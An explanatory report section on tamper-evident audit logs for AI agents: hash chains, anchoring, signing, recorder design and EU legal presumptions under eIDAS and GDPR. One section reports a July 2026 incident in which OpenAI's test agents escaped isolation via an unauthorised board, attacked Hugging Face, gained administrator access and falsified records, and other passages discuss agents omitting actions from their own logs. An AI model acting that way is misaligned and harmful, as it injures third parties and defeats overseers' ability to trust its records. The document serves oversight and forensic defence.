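If the intruder arrives after entry 500, the machine holds only *K*(501). To rewrite entry 400, the intruder would need *K*(400), which means running the hash function backwards. The verifier, who kept *K*(1), can compute each key in turn and check all the tags. The intruder can still forge entry 501 and everything after it.

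The intruder could also delete every entry after entry 450 and make it look as if the machine had crashed. Di Ma and Gene Tsudik, who named this the truncation attack, proposed keeping one combined tag for the whole log and overwriting it with each new entry. To make the shortened log pass verification, the intruder would need the combined tag from when entry 450 was written, which the machine no longer has.

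A verifier who holds *K*(1) could forge the entire log, so this version works only if everyone trusts the verifier. Signatures avoid the problem. The machine can create a new key pair every hour, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then destroy the old private key. Anyone can check the signatures, and a later intruder can't sign entries for a past hour.

None of this restrains the company itself. It could keep a copy of *K*(1) or of every hourly key, and outsiders cannot confirm that it destroyed them. Forward-secure keys protect an honest operator against a later intruder, but when the operator is the suspect, some of the evidence has to be outside its control.

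### Anchoring intervals

The company can put its entries in a Merkle tree and anchor the root. The insurer can then check the refund entry without seeing the others. For a log of a million entries, the proof consists of 20 digests (640 bytes).

Suppose the company's agents produce 100 entries a second and it anchors a root every ten minutes, so each batch holds 60,000 entries. The company anchors a batch at 2:00, the agent issues the refund at 2:03, and at 2:08 an employee replaces the entry with a harmless one and recomputes the chain. The anchor at 2:10 then covers the false entry, and its proof will always be valid. If the employee had waited until 2:11, the replacement would not have matched the anchored root. On Bitcoin the employee would have more time, because the root has to wait for a block.

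Forward-secure keys partly close this gap. An intruder who broke in at 2:08 couldn't replace the 2:03 entry, because the machine would already have destroyed that entry's key, but the company could if it had kept a copy of the key.

Shorter intervals cost more, and Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated by how much. Their recorder, published in September 2026, stores each action with the policy checks it went through, any human approval, the command that ran and its effect. It groups entries into batches and includes the previous batch's root in the next one, so that a missing batch leaves a visible break. They measured the computation needed for each anchor on a test network, then assumed typical fees for Ethereum and for a cheaper network built on top of it. These are the costs of anchoring 100,000 entries:

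| Entries per anchor | Longest time open to rewriting, at one entry a second | Ethereum | Cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The cost depends on the number of anchors, not the number of entries. The company's 144 anchors a day would cost about $990 on Ethereum or 33 cents on the cheaper network.

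Recording an entry took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain text log. The complete system detected every edit, deletion and change of order in the tests. It also detected every fork, in which someone makes two logs with the same beginning and different endings. No version without an anchor detected forks, because each branch is consistent on its own. Nearly all the test data came from a simulated agent, with only 38 actions from real ones, but detection depends more on the log's structure than on what the agent does.

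A dishonest company could keep two logs from the start, anchor both, and later show the insurer whichever looks better. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme, the company announces its ledger account in advance and numbers its batches. Only the first anchor for each number counts, and a second one is evidence of cheating. The company could also delay an anchor while it decides what to do about an embarrassing event, so someone has to watch for late anchors.

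### Who signs the entries

An outsider could invent a complete log, chain it and anchor it. A signature by the company's logging component, together with a certificate for its key, shows that the entries came from that component and makes it harder for the company to disown them later. Kao proves that nobody without the key can produce a valid record of an event the signer never signed, unless they can break the hash function or the signature scheme.

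The company can sign only the root of each ten-minute batch instead of signing every entry. A post-quantum ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,400 bytes, so signing a million entries separately would take at least 2.4 gigabytes. Signing the batch roots would take 17 signatures, or about 41 kilobytes.

The agent must not hold the signing key, because it could then sign a false account of its own actions. This principle is older than AI agents, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two controls from NIST's security catalogue, one on dividing duties among different parties and one on protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion.

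*HANSARD* (2026), a design for logging multi-agent systems, gives the keys to separate recorders, which keep them in protected hardware. The recorders sit at five points that an agent has to pass through to act: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Because the recorders are not agents, the text they record can't steer them.

Taking the key away from the agent achieves little if the recorder signs whatever the agent reports. If the agent writes "a manager approved this refund", the signature proves only that the recorder received those words. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no approval covering that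 email. For refunds, the system where the manager logs in should therefore sign each approval, and the approval should name the recipient and the amount.

### Saving the entry before the agent acts

Entries can also disappear without anyone cheating. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) describes an agent that issues a $450 refund moments before a database crash erases the last few seconds of writes. After the restart the chain is shorter but still valid, and nothing in it shows that an entry is missing. To prevent this, the recorder has to save the entry to disk before it lets the agent proceed.

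Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much waiting for each record to reach the disk slows down logging. In this design, first published in August, a program checks each of an agent's requests against a policy and returns a signed receipt that shows whether the record has reached the disk. The program handled 27,193 requests a second with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds when it didn't wait for the disk, and about 242 a second with a median delay of 16 milliseconds when it waited each time. Adding worker threads didn't help, because the program can write only one record at a time. The cryptography took a small part of the time, since building and signing a Merkle tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds.

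A delay of 16 milliseconds hardly matters for refunds. A customer who keeps the receipt can also demand the matching record later. Beshane concedes that a dishonest signer can still drop records before they enter a signed batch, or keep two versions of the log. The prototype also signs with a 256-bit elliptic curve, so its receipts may not stay reliable for long.

Shaw tested whether a log kept this way stays complete when other parts of the system fail. The tests covered 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, frozen programs, broken connections and full disks, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached the client was in the log. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed each write before saving it. With this setting, crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, but every chain still passed verification. Shaw found the losses only because the client had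 kept its own list of the answers it received.

The log also contained decisions that the client may never have acted on. In 287 cases the client got no answer, and in 4,548 the answer arrived after a two-second deadline. An auditor therefore can't treat an "allow" entry as proof that the payment took place.

An agent that must record every action has to stop when the recorder is down. The product that Shaw tested can either block the agent in that case or let it continue and mark the gap. By default, it lets the agent continue, so the refund company would have to change the setting to prevent this. Speed is also limited. On Shaw's laptop, one customer organisation could make about 58 decisions a second before delays became long.

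### Events that never reach the log

A recorder can't save an event it never receives, and Zhao proves that signing and anchoring can't make up for this. The proof compares two hypothetical histories of the same agent. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log, its signatures, its chain and any outside anchor are identical in both cases, so nobody who reads only that log can tell which history is real. The firm's mail gateway can be used to tell them apart, because a third email would have had to pass through it.

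In an experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

A claim about an agent is much easier to disprove than to support. One email without approval refutes the firm's statement, as long as the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the statement requires a record that would have shown any violation. For the refund agent, the best second record is probably the bank's. The company can compare it with the log to find payments without a log entry and log entries without a payment.

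Numbering events reveals some omissions from a log. In *HANSARD*, recorders number the events on each channel, so a jump from 42 to 44 shows that an entry is missing. An event that bypasses the recorder never gets a number, so its absence leaves no gap.

Brömme builds a whole design around this distinction in the September 2026 "black box" proposal, named after flight recorders. Anchoring covers only a record's integrity and date. Whether the record was an authentic account of the event, whether the events are in the right order and whether any are missing all depend on other controls. Brömme suggests a controller outside the agents' reach that

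- converts each event to a standard format, so that the same event always gives the same digest;
- numbers the event and links it to an earlier one;
- anchors important events, such as payments and approvals, at once, and routine messages in batches;
- regularly compares the stored records with their anchors, and anchors the results of those checks.

The proposal is plausible, but Brömme reports no experiments and so gives no evidence of how many events such a controller would miss or how much it would slow the agents down.

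The numbers in a log give the order in which events reached the controller, so if two agents act within a few milliseconds of each other, the later event may be numbered first. Bindschaedler and colleagues mark actions that ran at the same time, so that readers don't infer an order from the numbers. When the order matters, as with an approval and a payment, the payment request should contain the digest of the signed approval, which proves that the request was written after the approval.

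### The evidence in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when agents it had meant to isolate from each other began using an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a useful test of how much outsiders can establish from a company's ordinary records.

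The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. OpenAI had chosen an early set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. In that set, the investigators found the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack, and OpenAI found the writers of roughly 30% in a larger check. OpenAI then supplied a much broader set, and METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to an agent in the set.

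From this, METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. With one miss in 100, a standard statistical lower bound is about 95%, so "well over" is a best estimate, not a guarantee. The transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity. Most were missing a small part of what the agent had done, partly because resets of the agents' machines had erased recent history, and some ended too early.

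The board served as the kind of second record that Zhao recommends. Without it, the investigators would have had little idea how much was missing from the early set. It was imperfect because the same agents wrote both records. OpenAI had also selected most of the final transcripts because they mentioned the board, so an agent that never used the board could be absent from both.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate start and end times. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the others. Half of about 139,000 estimates were within roughly 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. When an agent had rarely seen the time, an estimate could be wrong by hours. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20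 actions for comparison, but said it could not do so for every action with the time and computing power available.

METR found that agents had falsified some records in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests. It also could not rule out later deletions or changes. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy.

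Anchoring and signing would have closed some of these gaps, but others arose at capture:

| Gap | What anchoring or signing would have done | What else OpenAI would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Possible changes to the board before 20 July | Exposed any change made after an anchor | Routine anchoring of the storage system's records, since OpenAI had not planned for a board |
| Missing action times | Given each entry a latest possible time | A clock time in every entry |
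| Transcripts absent from the early set | Made gaps visible in an anchored list of all runs | A numbered entry for each agent at launch |
| Activity lost in resets | Nothing | A recorder that copied each action to another machine at once |
| Messages sent through other services | Nothing | Recorders on those connections |
| Falsified entries | Preserved the false version | A recorder that the agents could not influence |

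Anchoring would have been most useful for the board and for the transcripts' integrity. OpenAI stated that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign of redaction, but the investigators had no earlier digests to check the transcripts against. Brömme similarly claims that, in this incident, outside commitments could have protected only the records captured and anchored before anyone tampered with them.

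The agents themselves also needed a way to prove who had written a message. On 13 July, one posted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages. The signatures could show that several messages came from the same key holder, but when a key was first published under an agent's name, no certificate or other evidence showed that it belonged to that agent. METR also found an agent that seemed to act on a signed message without checking the signature.

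Many of the transcripts the investigators collected were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found errors in its analysis. They saw no specific case of lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed one.

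## What laws, courts and official guidance accept

If the refund company and its insurer go to court, the result may depend on what the judge must accept about the log without further proof. The main EU rules are in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called eIDAS. A 2024 amendment extended them to electronic ledgers.

eIDAS covers both ordinary and "qualified" services. A qualified service comes from a provider that a national supervisory body has approved and continues to supervise. A court can't refuse to consider a signature, timestamp or ledger record solely because it is electronic or unqualified. What most qualified services add is a legal presumption, which means that the court accepts a particular fact unless the other side disproves it.

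### What a court presumes about each qualified service

| Qualified service | What the court presumes | What a party still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | Origin and integrity | When the organisation sealed the file |
| Timestamp | Date, time and integrity | Who vouched for the file |
| Ledger | The order of the records and their integrity | Origin and clock time |
| Archive | Origin and integrity during storage | When the file was made |
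| Registered delivery | Sender, recipient, integrity, and the times of sending and receipt | Who wrote the contents |

Under eIDAS, only individuals can sign. Organisations use seals, which work the same way technically. The table omits qualified signatures because eIDAS gives them the legal effect of handwritten signatures instead of a listed presumption. None of the presumptions covers whether a record is true or complete.

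The law therefore treats proof of a file's origin separately from proof that it existed at a given time, much as the cryptography does. The EUR-Lex text defines a seal as data that ensures another file's "origin and integrity", and a timestamp as evidence that a file "existed at that time". If a stranger downloaded GLM-5.2 and got a qualified timestamp for the weights the same day, a European court would presume that the date was right and that the file had not changed since. The court would have no reason to presume that the stranger had made the model.

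If Z.ai put a qualified seal on the weights, the court would presume that the seal came from Z.ai, but not that Z.ai had made it on a particular date. The date matters because eIDAS tests whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing or sealing, and a certificate loses its validity only from the moment it is revoked. If a thief stole Z.ai's sealing key in March and Z.ai revoked the certificate in May, a file that the thief sealed in April would pass this test. The court would presume that the file came from Z.ai, and Z.ai would have to produce evidence of the theft.

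Of the signing methods in the OpenSSF format, only an ordinary certificate could support a qualified seal. A certificate for a seal has to confirm the name of a legal person, but a bare key has no certificate and a Sigstore certificate names a login account. The seal is qualified only if the certificate comes from a qualified provider and the private key is in a certified device. Signatures that don't meet these requirements are still admissible, but the party relying on one has to convince the court that it is reliable.

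Each EU country publishes a trusted list of its qualified providers. The list gives the names and public keys of the certificate authorities that a verifier should accept for a qualified seal. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2164* (2025), the lists include providers' past and current status. Someone checking a 2026 seal in 2036 could therefore find out whether the authority was qualified when it issued the certificate.

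### Delivery and storage

Registered delivery could make it harder for an evaluator to commit to two opposite reports and reveal only one. If the evaluator sends the digest of one report to a regulator through a qualified delivery service before the test, a court would presume that the evaluator sent that digest and that the regulator received it at the stated time, so the evaluator could not easily claim later to have sent the other one. The evaluator could still have sent the other digest to somebody else, so the regulator has to be the agreed recipient.

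Qualified archives are useful for files that must outlast the cryptography protecting them. The archive has to keep a file legible and protect it from loss and alteration beyond the technical lifetime of its signatures. It can also automatically give an authorised user a report, signed or sealed by the provider, confirming that the presumption of integrity applies.

The presumption starts when the provider receives the file, so if a developer deposits altered weights, the presumption covers the altered weights. eIDAS also allows an archive to change a file's electronic format. That is sensible for a text document in an obsolete format, but converting model weights would change their digest, which would then no longer match the one recorded for the original file. A developer who archives model weights should therefore require the provider to keep the original bytes.

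### Qualified ledgers also need certificates

eIDAS treats ledgers less consistently than seals and timestamps. A qualified ledger has to establish the origin of its records, yet the court presumes only their order and integrity. The likely explanation is that the evidence of origin comes from the people who submit the records and not from the ledger itself.

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2531* (2025) supports this reading. It sets the reference standards for qualified ledgers, and a provider that follows them benefits from a presumption that its ledger meets the legal requirements. The standards divide the work as follows:

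- *Origin.* Users sign or seal their records, using qualified certificates.
- *Order.* The provider links the records with hashes, in a list or a tree, using a function such as SHA-256.
- *Integrity.* The provider protects the records with signatures or seals as well as hashes, so that any later change is immediately detectable.

A ledger that follows these standards thus combines ledger-anchored hashes with certificate-based signatures. The users' seals need a qualified certificate, but not the certified device that a fully qualified seal also requires. If Z.ai submitted a record with this lesser kind of seal, the court would presume that the record was unaltered and in the right place in the sequence, but not that it came from Z.ai. A fully qualified seal would add the presumption of origin.

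The presumption about order is most useful for audit logs. If a manager's approval is record 41 and an agent's payment is record 42, the company would not have to prove that the ledger received them in that order. It would still have to prove that the manager approved the payment before the agent made it, since records can arrive in a different order from the events they describe. A qualified timestamp suits an evaluation report better, because the date usually matters more than the sequence.

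The implementing regulation also requires the provider to publish a statement describing how participants in a shared ledger agree on entries and how long a user should wait before treating an entry as final. That would give lawyers a written rule to cite, whereas Bitcoin users rely on a convention such as waiting for six blocks.

Bitcoin could not easily become a qualified ledger, because a qualified provider has to create and manage such a ledger. According to LSTI's *Who is eIDAS Certification for Qualified Electronic Ledgers Aimed At?*, an operator seeking certification has to prove that it controls the validating computers, the keys and the governance, even if it uses public-blockchain technology. Nobody could prove that for Bitcoin because its miners are independent, which is also what attracts people who distrust operators.

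eIDAS does not cover trust services that a defined set of participants use only within a closed system created by their agreement. A private ledger that five AI companies kept only for each other could therefore fall outside the regulation, and its value as evidence would then depend on their contract and on national law.

### Whether anyone offers a qualified ledger

A provider can't start offering a qualified service until a trusted list shows its status. The list format that can show ledgers has applied only since 29 April 2026, under a European Commission decision.

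Spain's ISBE network is a candidate for qualified status. When ISBE began operating, the blockchain association Alastria described it as "positioned to become the first qualified blockchain network in Europe", which is promotional language but also means that ISBE was not yet qualified. The technical standards are recent too. CEN (2026), a European standards body, has issued a specification for ledger services, and inza.blog's *From qualified preservation of electronic signatures and seals to qualified chronological-order archiving* (2026) recounts a September meeting about standards for qualified distributed ledgers, which were still developing.

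For now, a developer should assume that qualified ledgers exist in law but that few or no providers offer them, and should check that a provider is on a trusted list before paying for its service. Qualified seals and timestamps have been part of eIDAS for longer, so a developer who needs a legal presumption soon is more likely to get it from those.

### A Bitcoin anchor before a European court

An OpenTimestamps proof probably meets the broad eIDAS definition of an electronic timestamp, because it connects a file to a time and gives evidence that the file existed by then. It does not meet the conditions for a qualified timestamp. A qualified timestamp must use an accurate time source linked to Coordinated Universal Time, whereas a Bitcoin miner can choose a block's time within a range of hours. A qualified provider must also sign or seal the timestamp, or protect it by an equivalent method.

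Suppose an evaluator relies on a Bitcoin anchor to show that a report on GLM-5.2 existed by 1 October, and the developer disputes this. The court can't exclude the anchor just because it isn't a qualified timestamp. But the evaluator would probably need an expert to explain the verification to the court, and the developer's expert could repeat the calculations. The date would be hard to establish only if the block were dated within a few hours of the deadline. With a qualified timestamp from 1 October, the evaluator would have to prove that the report existed by then only if the developer first produced evidence that the timestamp was wrong.

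Qualified timestamps and Bitcoin anchors therefore differ more in legal effect than in technical strength. An evaluator who has both for the same digest could rely on the timestamp in court and keep the anchor as a backup.

### Records that EU rules require

eIDAS governs how much weight a signature or timestamp carries, but it doesn't require an AI company to use one. Other EU laws require records or reports, and Brömme summarises three that may apply to AI systems.

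The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, and in some cases requires companies to retain the records. All three laws also require incident reports:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Generally within 15 days of becoming aware, with special rules for some severe incidents |
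| NIS2, a cybersecurity directive | Organisations classed as essential or important | Significant incidents | An early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and generally a final report within a month |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | An early warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours of becoming aware; the final deadline varies |

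The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other provisions will apply from 11 December 2027. NIS2 is a directive, so the details depend on each country's law.

Brömme presents anchoring as supporting evidence for these duties, not as a way to comply with them. An anchored log lets an auditor confirm that the records of an approval, and of the action the agent then took, have not changed since the company anchored them. If the approval was for $45 and the payment was for $450, the auditor can see the mismatch. The log doesn't determine whether an incident is reportable or who has to report it, and it can't show that a company's controls are adequate, because a company can accurately document a badly designed control.

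An anchored record can't show when a company first became aware of an incident, which is when some reporting deadlines start. Suppose an intruder breaks into the refund company's systems, and the company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The company anchors a security alert at 9 am on Monday and sends the warning at 8 am on Tuesday, apparently with an hour to spare. The anchor proves that the alert existed by Monday morning, but the regulator wants to know whether anyone at the company knew about the break-in on Sunday, and the anchor can't rule that out.

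The company would have better evidence if it regularly anchored all its alerts. If it had numbered them and anchored a batch on Sunday night, the regulator could check that the batch contained no warning of the intrusion. This would not prove that the company was unaware of the intrusion, because an employee might have learned of it by telephone. To help show whether the report met the deadline, a qualified delivery service could establish when the company sent it and when the authority received it.

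### Permanent ledgers and erasure

Audit logs often contain personal data, such as the name of a customer who received a refund. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, and eIDAS leaves the GDPR fully in force. But the implementing regulation on qualified ledgers defines a final record as one that has become irreversible, so nobody can modify or remove it. If the company wrote a customer's name into such a record, it could not carry out a valid request to erase it.

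Brömme proposes keeping prompts, transcripts and personal data in the company's own storage and putting only digests on the ledger, so that the company can delete the originals. Entries that contain only a name, a date and an amount are easy to guess, so each needs its own secret random value, as a hidden benchmark score does.

The company also has to change how it builds its hash chain. If each link is a hash of the full entry, nobody can recompute the chain after the company deletes one. The company can avoid this by hashing each entry separately and chaining the digests:

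```
d(i) = H( r(i) ‖ e(i) )
L(i) = H( L(i-1) ‖ d(i) )
```

Here *e(i)* is the entry and *r(i)* is its own random value. To erase entry 400, the company deletes *e*(400) and *r*(400) and keeps *d*(400). An auditor can still check every link, but can no longer find out what entry 400 contained or test guesses about it. The company has to delete every copy of the random value, including those in backups and in proofs it has given to others.

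The same method would let a dishonest company delete an embarrassing entry and blame a privacy request. To make that harder, the company could add a signed record of each deletion, with the entry's number, the date and the reason but not the customer's name. The auditor could then compare the number of deletions with the number of erasure requests the company received.

Deleting the entry and the random value makes the remaining digest useless for identifying anyone in practice, but the digest may still count as personal data in law. The implementing regulation, as published in Spain's official gazette (BOE), cites the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on blockchain. A company should check its design against those guidelines before anchoring records about people.

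Signatures can also put personal data on a ledger. A qualified certificate for a signature confirms the signer's name or pseudonym, which would remain on the ledger if the certificate were stored in a permanent entry. A certificate for a seal contains the organisation's name instead. A company can therefore reduce the problem by sealing its ledger entries in its own name and recording which employee approved each one in a separate file that it can delete.
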